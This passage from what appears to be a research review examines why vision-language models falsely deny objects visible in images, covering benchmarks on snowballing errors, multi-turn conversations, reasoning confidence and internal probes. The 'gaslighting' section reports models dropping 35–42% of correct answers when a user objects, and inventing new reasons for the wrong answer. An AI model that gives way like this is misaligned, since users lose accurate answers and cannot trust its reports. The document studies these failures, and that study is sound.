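| Radiologists | 43.1% | 2.5% | 60.7% | 14.9% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 68.3% | 8.0% | 77.8% | 29.4% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma | 71.8% | 25.0% | 76.7% | 52.5% | 16.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 43.6% | 8.7% | 51.4% | 17.2% | 24.5% |
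| MedVersa | 48.0% | 2.9% | 39.3% | 13.1% | 25.9% |
| Lingshu | 21.3% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 10.9% | 43.0% |

AIRead, a commercial model, missed fewer findings than the radiologists, but partly because it reported findings more readily. For lung opacity, both had a $d'$ of about 1.31, so AIRead was no better at telling patients with an opacity from those without one. For pleural effusion, it was slightly better, with a $d'$ of 1.88 against 1.78. Two of the study's authors hold shares in the company that makes AIRead, although an author with no ties to the company handled the data and analysis.

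The comparison also puts the radiologists at a disadvantage. Their reports had a median length of five words, and some of them worked extra shifts because of a doctors' strike. CT shows effusions and opacities too faint to see on an X-ray, so not everything they missed was visible on the X-rays.

Lingshu tended to leave findings out. It reported an opacity in 16% of the patients who had one and 11% of those who didn't, so its reports hardly depended on whether an opacity was there. It also missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, including a large one that the other models described.

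MedGemma recognized findings much better in its written reports than its multiple-choice answers would suggest. In multiple choice, MedGemma-4B denied 82% of visible pleural effusions and 80% of visibly enlarged hearts. In its reports, MedGemma mentioned 72% of the effusions and 73% of the enlarged hearts, even though some were presumably too subtle to see on an X-ray. It also reported many effusions that weren't there, but it reported effusions far more often in patients who had them than in patients who didn't, which it could hardly have done if it generally failed to see them. The two tests used different patients, and Lim and colleagues don't state which size of MedGemma they used. Even so, the contrast suggests that the multiple-choice format greatly inflates MedGemma's false-denial rate.

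MedGemma does less well on a stricter test of reports. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from ten models with radiologists' reports on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies. MedGemma-4B conveyed 34% of the clinically significant findings without a major mistake, and CheXagent-2, the best model, conveyed 49%. These figures include important normal findings, and a mistake about a finding's location or severity can count as a failure to convey it.

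Corbière and colleagues also scored a fixed report that calls everything normal for every patient. It had 2.53 significant errors per study, and seven of the ten models had more. All ten missed or contradicted fewer findings than the fixed report did, but most of them lost that advantage by adding findings that the radiologist hadn't reported. The seven models' higher error counts therefore don't mean that they usually write "normal".

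### Stock phrases and explicit denials

Radiologists often describe a normal X-ray in standard phrases, so a model can learn to write "no pleural effusion" without relying much on the image. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) counted 15,829 reports in the MIMIC training data that read simply "No acute cardiopulmonary process". When *SemEnrich* (2026) added missing normal statements to training reports, the resulting model wrote more such statements. These phrases might help explain why MedGemma-4B chose "No evidence of X" so often, but nobody has tested this directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, chose negations about as often, so specialised medical training can't be the whole explanation.

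*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an example of how a stock phrase can become a false denial. A generated report says that the lungs are clear, with "no visible signs of consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", and the answer key marks this sentence as false. The label applies to the whole sentence, so it doesn't show which of the three findings was visible.

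Most studies of reports don't count explicit denials separately. Lim and colleagues used a program to extract only the findings that each report affirms, so a report that never mentions an effusion and one that states "no effusion" both count as missing it. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) cautions that its "omission" items can't be used to test omission or negated wording separately. Models may also copy omissions from radiologists. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of intensive-care reports that leave out an enlarged heart because the doctor only wanted to check the position of a tube.

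Corbière and colleagues' method does distinguish between leaving a finding out of a report and contradicting it. Their detailed results for one CT model, NV-Reason-CT, come closest to a count of false denials in reports. They had the model write reports on 1,549 chest CT scans. In one report, it wrote that there were no enlarged lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, where the radiologist had measured a 13 mm node. Across all the reports, it got a finding's status wrong 1,490 times, or about once per scan. That total includes normal findings that the model called abnormal, so the number of false denials must be lower.

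## Does a model deny what it sees to stay consistent with its earlier answer?

When a model repeats a denial, asking the same question about the same image in a new conversation can show whether the earlier text is the cause. The size of the effect is the difference in how often the model says no:

$$\Delta = P(\text{no} \mid v, x, h) - P(\text{no} \mid v, x)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the question and $h$ is the earlier exchange that contains the denial. If the earlier exchange makes no difference, $\Delta$ is zero, however often the model repeats the denial.

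Suppose a model looks at 100 photographs of dogs and says there is no dog in 10 of them. Asked again in the same conversations, it repeats that denial for 9 of the 10. Asking about the same 10 photographs in new conversations shows how many of those denials the earlier text explains. If the model denies 8 of the dogs there, the earlier text explains only one denial, but if it denies 4, the earlier text explains five. The test has to use the same 10 photographs because they are probably harder than the other 90.

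A researcher can also write the denial into all 100 conversations as if it were the model's own. This tests whether an earlier denial can stop the model from reporting a dog it would otherwise report, though the model might never have written that sentence itself. With either method, it helps to include conversations with neutral earlier text, to check whether extra text of any kind changes the answers.

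Even a large $\Delta$ would not show that the model has a motive, such as avoiding contradiction. In ordinary writing, a sentence describing a dog seldom follows one saying that there is no dog, and a model trained to predict text can learn this pattern. "To stay consistent" is therefore shorthand for the answer depending on earlier text.

### False descriptions in a conversation

Researchers call it snowballing when an early error leads a model to make later errors that it would not otherwise make. They had described it in text-only models by 2023, according to *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which looked for it in VLMs. In a small first study, GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 described pictures and then answered questions about the mistakes in their descriptions. They also answered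 the same questions separately, outside the conversation. When a model had answered a question correctly separately, more than 59% of its answers in the conversation repeated the earlier mistake. This is close to the test described above, because the mistakes were the models' own.

Their main test, MMHalSnowball, uses planted mistakes instead. It has 4,973 questions about photographs. For each one, ChatGPT wrote a description that got the relevant detail wrong, for example by giving a skateboarder red trousers instead of blue ones. The conversation starts with a request to describe the picture, followed by the false description as the model's reply and then the question. As controls, Zhong and colleagues replaced the false description with a true one or with an exchange unrelated to the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

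| Model | Question alone | After an irrelevant exchange | After a true description | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 65.4 | 89.3 | 15.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 74.7 | 93.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 74.6 | 87.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | not reported | not reported | 52.0 |

All 15 open models lost at least 31 percentage points after a false description. Most lost only a few points after an irrelevant exchange, so the mere presence of extra text can't explain much of the loss. True descriptions improved the models' results, which suggests that models depend on earlier text because a description of a picture is usually right and using it usually helps.

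Comparing overall accuracies can understate how often earlier text changes an answer, as GPT-4V's results show. After the false description, it gave wrong answers to 27.7% of the questions that it had answered correctly when asked alone, or about 17% of all questions. Its overall loss was smaller because it also correctly answered some questions that it had got wrong or refused to answer alone, which offset half of these errors.

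None of this measures false denial directly. Most of the planted errors swap one colour, animal or other detail for another. The rest add something absent, and the model is then asked whether it is there. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 98.8% of these invented objects, all of which it had correctly rejected when asked without the planted text. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to agree contributes to this. After a planted denial, that tendency would push the model to say yes and contradict the earlier text, so the 98.8% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would deny something visible.

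Ending the question with a request to answer based on the image didn't help. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 15.0% to 13.4%. It rose to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues blended the model's scores for each next word with the scores it produced from the image and question alone. A stronger blend raised accuracy to 59.4% but made the model worse at using the conversation when the task required it. Its accuracy at picking out a six-digit number mentioned earlier fell from 93% to 50%.

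### Six turns with a false premise

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to six-turn conversations. In turn 1 the user asks about something basic, such as what an object is or how many there are, and in turn 2 about finer details and positions. The question in turn 3 assumes something false, for example by asking why an object that isn't in the picture is running. In turn 4 the user refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and in turn 5 asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. In turn 6 the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

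The benchmark has 4,992 such conversations. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 of them, with GPT-5 judging the replies. The table shows the percentage of correct replies for six of the models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 34.0 | 51.5 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 72.1 |
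| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the false premise about half the time when it first came up, but rarely did so two turns later. The rejection rates of GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 held fairly steady from turn 3 to turn 5, so this kind of snowballing is not inevitable.

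Jiang and colleagues conclude from the recovery in turn 6 that the models never lose the visual information, and that the accumulated text suppresses it. They may well be right, but each turn asks a different question, so differences between turns also reflect how hard the questions are. All 11 models did much worse in turn 2 than in turn 1, before anything false had entered the conversation. Most did better in turn 6 than in turn 1, which suggests that the last question is fairly easy, perhaps because being asked to look again implies that something is wrong.

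The benchmark mostly measures fabrication. The correct reply in turn 3 is that the thing asked about is not in the picture, so a model that rejected every premise would do well on that turn. Such a model would probably also deny things that are visible, but this would hardly lower its benchmark score.

### Clues that arrive one at a time

A planted error or a misleading user may have effects that an ordinary conversation doesn't. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, November 2026) used only true statements from the user and let the models write their own replies. It covers 10,023 questions about 6,822 short videos. A typical question is "Which object in this video am I thinking of?", with two to seven clues, such as "It collides with something blue", that together leave one possible answer. Other questions ask when something happens.

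The model receives 24 frames of the video in the first message, and they stay in its input throughout. Suresh and colleagues presented the clues in three ways: in a single paragraph, as a list in a single message, or one per turn with the model's replies kept in the conversation. They scored only the final answer. The models were free to reply to the early clues that they needed more information.

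On average, the 18 models answered 50.0% of the questions correctly with the list and 39.3% when the clues came one at a time. Models kept 97.0% of their single-paragraph accuracy with the list and 75.2% over several turns, and the difference is the headline figure of 21.8 points. Every model lost accuracy, from 3.9 percentage points for o3 to 20.6 for InternVL3.5-8B. GPT-5.4 lost 11.5, but it is older than the GPT-6.1 Sol that Luo and colleagues tested on missing parts.

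The list and the conversation contain the same clues in the same order, so the loss must come from splitting the message into turns. But the split moves the question further from the end, scatters the clues, and puts the model's own early guesses between them, all at the same time.

To isolate the effect of the guesses, Suresh and colleagues took 3,218 of the recorded conversations, edited the model's earlier replies, and had it answer the last turn again. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

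| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Replaced with "Noted." | Replaced with a wrong answer | Replaced with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
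| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |

Deleting the models' earlier replies raised all six models' scores by 2.4 to 12.1 points, even though some of those replies were presumably correct.

Planting a wrong earlier answer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 2.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 28.9. These drops are relative to conversations with the models' own replies, many of which were already wrong, so a comparison with no earlier answer is more informative. In that comparison, GPT-4.1 fell from 53.8% to 46.0%, losing about one in seven of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 50.8% to 15.7%, losing more than two thirds, and the other four models lost between 56% and 76%. Most of these models therefore often dropped a correct answer they would otherwise have given, even with the video still in view.

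The "Noted." column is good evidence against inferring a motive from such results. Kimi-VL-A3B did much worse with these replies because it ended 2,126 of the 3,218 conversations by answering "Noted." instead of naming an object or a time. It was continuing a pattern in the text, and "Noted." makes no claim that it could have been trying to stay consistent with.

Suresh and colleagues also tested three models with a more helpful user on 150 of the questions. After each wrong guess, this user picked a clue that ruled the guess out whenever one was available. The models still did 10 to 23 points worse than with a single paragraph, and deleting their replies raised their scores by 7 to 15 points. In one example the researchers chose as an illustration, a model gave the same object as its answer for seven turns although five clues about collisions had excluded it.

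### Hiding the replies without moving anything

Deleting the replies also moves everything after them closer to the video frames, and that alone might improve the answers. These models track the order of their input by giving each token a position number, and these numbers influence how strongly tokens affect one another.

Reply masking prevents the model from using its earlier replies without shifting the positions of the other tokens, as deletion does. Five open models gained 2.2 to 12.6 points from masking, about as much as from deletion, so the shift in position can't be the main reason deletion helps. Like deletion, though, masking gives the model less text to process, which could explain some of the gain.

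The model's earlier replies explain only part of the loss. Masking them closed about three quarters of the gap between the conversation and the single paragraph for InternVL3.5-14B, but only about a quarter for LLaVA-Video-7B. Leaving the replies in place and repeating the full question and all the clues in the last turn also improved results, by 1.6 to 11.7 points. Someone who doubts an answer can get both benefits by starting a new conversation and putting the full question and all the clues in one message.

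### Do the models still use the video?

If a model bases its final answer on its earlier replies, what the video shows should matter less. Suresh and colleagues tested this by turning some frames plain grey. In one version they greyed frames that showed the evidence for the right answer, and in another the same number of other frames. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the answer depends on the evidence, and it would be zero for a model that ignored the video.

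Seven models had an average difference of 15.0 points when all the clues came in one paragraph. The difference fell to 5.7 when the clues came over several turns, and rose back to 13.7 when the researchers deleted the models' replies. Lower accuracy leaves less room for a difference, but it can't explain most of the drop, because accuracy fell by only a little over a quarter between the paragraph and the turns, whereas the models' sensitivity to the evidence, as measured by this difference, fell by more than 60%. o3 was the exception, with a difference of 15.7 points even when its replies were kept.

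A model can reasonably depend less on the frames when an earlier reply already describes the video correctly. But the result rules out one explanation for the loss, that the models couldn't extract the evidence from the frames, because they used that evidence once their own replies were removed.

The study has no questions about whether something is present, which is its most important limitation for understanding false denial. A model that sticks to "the red cube" when the correct answer is the green cylinder has chosen the wrong object, but it hasn't denied that the cylinder exists.

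### Confidence that grows with the reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can also produce its own misleading history within a single reply. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how the probability of the final answer changes as the reasoning text gets longer. In their opening example, the model answers 3 inches when the right answer is 2. The probability of "3" rises sharply as the reasoning converges on it, and ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

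On a set of visual mathematics problems, confidence rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. By the end of the text, a high probability mostly meant that the answer followed from what the model had just written, whether or not it was correct.

To check that explanation, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the mentions of the answer raised the score to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

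Reasoning that includes "I see no spoon" would presumably make a final "No" almost certain in the same way, whether or not the spoon is visible. But the masking experiment kept the answer fixed and changed only its probability, so it doesn't show that reasoning causes more wrong answers. Reasoning made this model more accurate on the mathematics problems (from 63.6% to 70.4%) and less accurate on the general-knowledge questions (from 55.9% to 52.1%).

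A confident denial after a page of reasoning deserves no extra trust. Welch and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, agreement between ten separately generated answers was a more reliable guide than the model's confidence after reasoning. Separate answers don't share their reasoning, so an accidental early mistake in one can't spread to the others. But if the model misses the object every time, the answers would still agree that it isn't there.

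### Models that deny what they have just mentioned

Models don't always stay consistent with their earlier text. In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found many cases where a model mentioned an object and then denied that it was in the image. They had eight VLMs write a caption, an inference or a story about each of 5,000 COCO photographs, then asked each model whether the objects it had mentioned were in the image. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, wrote a story with a few books on a windowsill. The books were in the photograph, but when asked about them, the model replied that no book was visible.

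Stories legitimately contain invented things, so "no" is often the right answer. Long and colleagues report what share of the "no" answers were wrong, which was 35.8% for Qwen2.5-VL after stories. This isn't a false-denial rate, since it leaves out the visible objects that the model correctly confirmed. Their other figures make it possible to calculate the share of visible, mentioned objects that each model denied:

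| Model | "No" answers that were wrong: captions | "No" answers that were wrong: stories | Visible objects denied: captions | Visible objects denied: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.6% | 35.8% | 7.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.6% | 30.5% | 7.1% | 16.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.8% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemma3 | 17.4% | 17.8% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.3% | 18.8% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

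The two measures give opposite results. Models say "no" about many more objects after stories than after captions, and most of those objects really are absent. Wrong "no" answers are therefore a smaller share of all "no" answers after stories, but all eight models denied a larger share of the visible objects.

A model that has just written fiction may treat everything in it as made up, which would be an effect of the earlier text but the opposite of consistency. Another possible explanation is that stories and captions mention different objects, and those in the stories are harder to detect. COCO's labelling mistakes could also matter. Long and colleagues didn't ask the same questions without the earlier text, so even the basic comparison for $\Delta$ is missing.

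The wording of the question strongly affected one model, LLaVA-1.5. When asked whether an object was "physically depicted in the provided image", it falsely denied about 14% of all the objects in its captions, compared with 3% when asked the plain question. A researcher who changed the wording between the first and second question could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the conversation.

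### When the user contradicts a correct answer

Earlier text can also come from the user. A user might reply "No, there isn't" to a model's correct answer, "There is a spoon". If the model then agrees, it falsely denies the spoon by abandoning its earlier answer.

*Don't Deceive Me* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes GaslightingBench, a benchmark that tests whether models change their answers when a user contradicts them. It has 1,287 multiple-choice questions about images in 20 categories, each with a misleading statement that the user makes after the model's first answer. In the paper's example, the user insists that a picture of one pineapple shows two, and the model agrees.

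*Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason at length are better at resisting a user's false objections. The test used university exam questions, visual mathematics problems and scientific charts. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user objected with a message such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer."

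| Model | Correct before the objection | Correct after it | Share of correct answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.2% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | 41.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 40.5% | 42% |

The models often made up new reasons for the wrong answer. In one case, a model first identified four people wearing hats, then counted five after the objection and described the fifth.

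Zhu and colleagues then built GaslightingBench-R, a set of 1,025 questions on which accuracy fell by more than 53 points on average. They had favoured questions on which these same three models had given way, which made the drop larger. The 35% to 42% in the table is the better estimate of how models behave in general, at least for models from early 2025.

Another weakness of the test is that it challenges only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. In real use, people also object to wrong answers, including false denials, and the model should then change its answer. A fair test would include both kinds of objection and check whether the model changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. The questions are also about exams, mathematics and charts, so models could withdraw a simple observation such as "There is a spoon" at quite a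 different rate.

### What decides between holding on and giving way?

Models in these studies kept wrong answers and also gave up right ones. Both could happen if the answer depends on the image and several pieces of text, each with a certain weight, whereas a tendency to repeat earlier answers or to agree with the user would seem to explain only one of the two. No study here measured all those weights in the same model, but the results suggest some factors that affect them.

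Models seem more likely to change an answer when the user says it is wrong than when the user gives a fact that implies it is wrong. In the video study, the user never told the model it was wrong, and models often kept a guess even after a clue ruled it out. In the other study, the reply "No, that's incorrect" added no new fact but made models drop more than a third of their correct answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

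Jiao and colleagues noticed that models resisted a misleading statement better when they could reply freely than when they had to choose from listed options. A model asked a yes/no question after a contradiction can't write that the statement is wrong, as it could in a free reply. Tests with fixed options may therefore overstate how often models accept misleading statements in ordinary conversation.

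Prompting the model to use the image has had mixed results. In MM-Snowball, accuracy recovered when the user asked for a closer look, but in MMHalSnowball, a request to rely on the image did not help. Changing the model's internal processing has worked better. Jiao and colleagues shifted attention (the weights that determine how much each token influences the others) from text that carried little information to the image. Without retraining, this produced a 48.2% reduction in how often a misleading statement led LLaVA-1.5 to a wrong answer. In many of those cases, the image tokens must already have contained enough information for the right answer.

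How clearly the image shows the object should matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image alone makes "yes" 20 times as likely as "no" for a dog in the middle of the frame, and 3 times as likely for a dog half hidden behind a sofa. If an earlier denial multiplies the odds of "no" by ten, the odds of "yes" fall to 2 to 1 for the first dog, which the model still reports, and to 3 to 10 for the second, which it denies. In signal detection theory, the earlier denial would act like a stricter criterion for saying "yes" and would mostly affect objects that the model detects only weakly.

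### From snowballing to false denial

These experiments plant wrong colours, wrong objects, invented objects or wrong guesses, or they let a user object to an answer. None of them plants a false denial and then asks whether the visible thing is there. We can therefore only infer from related effects that an earlier "There is no dog" makes a model more likely to deny a visible dog.

It is reasonable to infer that an earlier denial can lead a model to keep denying what it sees. In the video study, most of the models dropped more than half of their otherwise correct answers after a planted wrong one, and it would be odd if denials had no such effect. The size of the effect is much harder to guess, because denials differ from the planted errors in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

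A model that tends to say yes would resist a planted denial more than a planted fabrication, because its bias would counter the denial but reinforce the fabrication. For a model with a strict criterion for saying yes, such as GPT-5 on ORIC-Bench, the bias would reinforce the denial instead. A visible object also leaves traces in the image tokens that can counteract the text, whereas no specific part of an image shows that an object is absent.

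The negation might weaken the effect. "There is no dog" contains the word "dog", and a model that gives too little weight to "no" could be more likely to report a dog after reading it. That seems unlikely in the best current models, but it could matter in small ones like SmolVLM2-500M, if Erol is right that it ignores the word "not".

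## Does the model fail to see the feature, or see it and still answer no?

When a model denies a visible object, its internal state may lack evidence of the object, or may contain evidence that doesn't determine the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) calls the first a visual-representation failure and the second a visual-utilization failure. A better image encoder could supply missing evidence, but it would not help much if the model already has the evidence and doesn't use it.

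The user gets the same "no" in both cases, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model.

### Attention on the spoon

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and plotting one head's attention weights over the image patches gives an attention map. Si and colleagues used "localization heads", which other researchers had found to reliably give high weights to the image regions showing the things a text mentions. In the spoon example, these heads gave high weights to the spoon's region while the model answered that there was no spoon. Si and colleagues conclude that the model had captured the spoon's features but matched them to the word "spoon" with too little confidence.

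They then changed the attention weights. Raising attention to the high-scoring regions shifted answers towards "yes", and raising it to the low-scoring regions shifted them towards "no". This happened whether or not the object was in the picture and whether or not the original answer was right.

So attention affects the answer, but attention to a region doesn't prove that the model recognised the object there. If more attention to the high-scoring region also produces a "yes" for absent objects, that region may just be the part of the picture that looks most like the object. Si and colleagues say that a model that reports a sink in a bathroom without one has mistaken part of the toilet for a sink. Similarly, the heads might attend to a hand holding something thin without the model identifying a spoon. The spoon is Si and colleagues' only worked example of a denial, and they don't report how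 often the heads attend to objects that the model denies.

They also observe that the high-scoring patches tend to cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. If so, the attention map contains information about whether the object is present that the answer doesn't fully reflect.

Si and colleagues based a correction on this pattern. It finds the centre of the quarter of patches with the most attention, then slightly raises attention in a square around that centre with the same total area as those patches. It measures how this changes each head's output and adds four times that change to the outputs of the most important quarter of heads. If the patches cluster, the square covers the object and the change favours "yes", but if they scatter, the square includes many low-scoring patches, which favour "no".

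They compared this with visual contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing the model's scores for the real image with its scores for a distorted one. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| POPE version and method | Accuracy | False denials | Fabrications | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, unmodified | 84.83% | 363 | 92 | 2.2 |
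| Popular, contrastive decoding | 85.65% | 244 | 187 | 2.1 |
| Popular, attention correction | 87.60% | 253 | 119 | 2.4 |
| Adversarial, unmodified | 83.60% | 357 | 135 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, contrastive decoding | 79.31% | 313 | 308 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial, attention correction | 85.80% | 330 | 96 | 2.3 |

On the adversarial version, contrastive decoding removed about 45 denials and added about 170 fabrications. The attention correction reduced both errors there and raised sensitivity, which a shift towards "yes" alone could not do. The clustering seems to matter, because accuracy on the adversarial version fell below that of the unmodified model when Si and colleagues boosted the high-scoring patches themselves instead of the square.

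The exact figures are doubtful, however. A given method should make the same number of denials on each version of POPE, because the versions differ only in their absent objects and Si and colleagues always took the most likely token. The unmodified model came close to this, but the corrected one made about 275, 253 and 330 denials. For contrastive decoding on the random version, the published accuracy and F1 together imply more denials than total errors, which is impossible. The settings may have differed between versions, or the table may contain mistakes.

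Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied attention on a larger scale, using pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer to each question. Deeper layers gave that region more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model's answer was wrong. In one of their examples, the model declines to answer although the evidence is visible and its deeper layers attend to it.

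The researchers then darkened the parts of each picture that received little attention and asked again. Across eight models and four tests, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 points on average. The technique is useful, but the gain is weak evidence that the models had already seen what they needed, because darkening the distractions also makes the picture easier for the encoder to process. For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, the attention maps came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of a memory problem. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is therefore not evidence about that model's own attention. The tests also mostly involve reading text, and a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit.

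### What probes can recover

A linear probe tests more directly what a model's vectors contain. It is a linear classifier like the one that detected negations in CLIP's text encoder, but it is trained to recover facts about the picture, such as an object's colour, from those vectors.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applied this to pictures that contradict expectations, such as a blue banana. The probe recovered "blue" with nearly the same confidence whether the model then answered "blue" or "yellow". *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' answers with a direct readout of their image encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The encoders did much better than the full models, which often performed close to chance. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder, so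 the information was not lost in the later layers. Tuning the prompts helped only somewhat.

The closest test of false denial, which concerns presence rather than colour or depth, is in *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and tested whether its CLIP image encoder could detect the objects. Using CLIP's text encoder, they scored each picture against the caption "A photo of a [object]" and judged from the score whether the object was present. CLIP was right 83.0% of the time and found 98.3% of the objects that were present. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model's expectations cause most of the errors.

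The published precision of 83.7% makes this result much less impressive. It implies that about 82% of these questions concerned present objects, so always answering "present" would have scored 82%. It also implies that CLIP labeled about 85% of the absent objects "present". CLIP did separate present from absent objects to some extent ($d'$ of about 1.1), but because it labeled objects "present" so readily, its recall of 98.3% doesn't show that it clearly registered the objects LLaVA labeled absent.

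Ren and colleagues also found that LLaVA's answer probabilities with and without the picture were more alike when the answer was wrong. This fits the model answering from expectation, but it equally fits the model never detecting the object, since an undetected object can't change the probabilities.

### How many errors had the evidence available?

Veikherman and colleagues tried to quantify each kind of failure. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They looked for evidence inside the models with a logit lens, which applies the final step that turns a vector into scores for words to vectors at earlier layers. For a red traffic light, they checked whether "red" ranked above other colours in the image tokens that cover the light. A probe then combined these rankings across layers. The image tokens come before the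 question, so the question can't have influenced them.

The probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound:

$$\text{share of errors with evidence} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{original picture})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{noisy picture})}$$

Both probabilities refer to questions that the model originally got wrong. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of these pictures, and the published bound implies that this rose to about 69% after the researchers added noise to the object. If the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as it does in the noisy pictures, missing evidence can explain at most about 15.6/69, or 22.5%, of the errors. The evidence was therefore present in at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors.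 For Qwen, the figure is at least 61.0%.

These shares probably don't apply to false denials. Every object in the study was present, so the study didn't test whether the probe could tell present objects from absent ones. The probe may also have picked up associations. For example, the tokens for a table could rank "wood" highly because most tables are wooden, even if the model had not registered this table's surface.

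The researchers then increased the model's attention to the object's region at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained.

A probe can also recover information that plays no part in the answer. *To See or To Please* trained probes to tell whether a model had received a real picture or a black one, and they were at least 99% accurate for all nine models. Yet the models made up an answer about the black picture between 1.1% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the model. The study also cites experiments in which probes could recover the right answer from a model's middle layers, but changing those layers had no effect on the output.

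Experiments that alter the model are therefore stronger evidence. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found neurons in LLaVA-1.5 that respond differently when a word in the question has no match in the picture. Setting 900 of them to zero, about 0.25% of the model's neurons, lowered the share of correct "no" answers from 48.0% to 41.5%. False denials also fell, from 4.8% to 4.0%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. So the model has an internal signal for absence that contributes to "no" answers. This signal presumably sometimes fires for visible things, though zeroing these neurons removed only about a sixth of the false denials.

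### Clarity against expectation

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) examined whether models follow the picture or their expectation when the two conflict. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. The model completes a statement about the picture, and the researchers record whether it prefers "eagle" or "parrot". They tested 11 open models with eight different designs, using only items where the model gave the expected answer without a picture. With clear pictures, the models still followed the picture 64% to 82% of the time.

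Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula for each model:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{picture wins})}{P(\text{expectation wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ measures how clear the picture is and equals 1 for an unaltered picture. The strength of the expectation, $\pi$, is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without a picture. The weights $a$ and $b$ were reliably positive in 10 of the 11 models, and the effect of clarity did not noticeably depend on the strength of the expectation.

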